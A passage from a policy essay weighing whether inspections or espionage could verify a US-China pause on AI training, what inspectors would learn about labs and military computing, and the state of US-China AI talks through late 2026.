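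The INF Treaty fits the theory fairly well. Inspectors visited missile bases that were about to lose their missiles, so there was less to protect. American officials had begun to worry about Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites, which gave them a second reason to drop the demand to inspect any site.

AI Frontiers argues that AI laboratories have few secrets left. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a determined state can recruit staff or break into the network. The AI Futures Project agrees that American companies are far from secure against state spies. It puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because some of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods.

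Even if spying is that easy, the two states would still need inspectors. A secret loses its value after a single leak, whereas confirming a pause takes reliable information for as long as the pause lasts. Harack and colleagues think spies and hackers can uncover important facts but are unlikely to provide such information steadily. So the reply partly succeeds. Inspectors would probably expose training methods somewhat sooner than spies would, but a rival could make less use of them during a pause.

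But besides training methods, inspectors would learn where the most important machines are, how the company protects them and how an attacker might damage them. AI Frontiers itself suggests that if a country refused inspections or withdrew from them, its rival could slow its AI development by corrupting training data or sabotaging chips. Any earlier inspections would make those attacks easier. Some companies also work for armies and intelligence agencies, which may keep their secrets much better than the companies do.

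Governments could reduce the exposure by keeping military computing in separate buildings, or by using AI programs as auditors and wiping their memories after each visit, as the AI Futures Project suggests. A neutral data centre would reveal even less, but nobody has built one. For now, the exposure looks like a moderate problem for commercial training and a severe one for anything a military depends on.

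### Talks between the United States and China

In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, US vice president JD Vance was asked whether America would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

The two governments have agreed on very little that would answer him. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests as a starting point for talks on other military uses. Axios reported that after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two sides planned a further exchange by November. None of these arrangements limits AI development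 or lets inspectors in.

Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to use it to gain time for research on controlling AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had the more modest aim of getting each country to make its own systems safer and learn more about the other's safety practices.

Analysts also disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to limits. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that constrain China's AI development, with modest constraints on America's. Brookings objects that this treats the talks like arms control. The industry analyst Paul Triolo instead expects the talks to produce a way to manage crises. A crisis system could reduce the danger from an accident without any inspections, but it would not show either government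 whether the other had stopped training.
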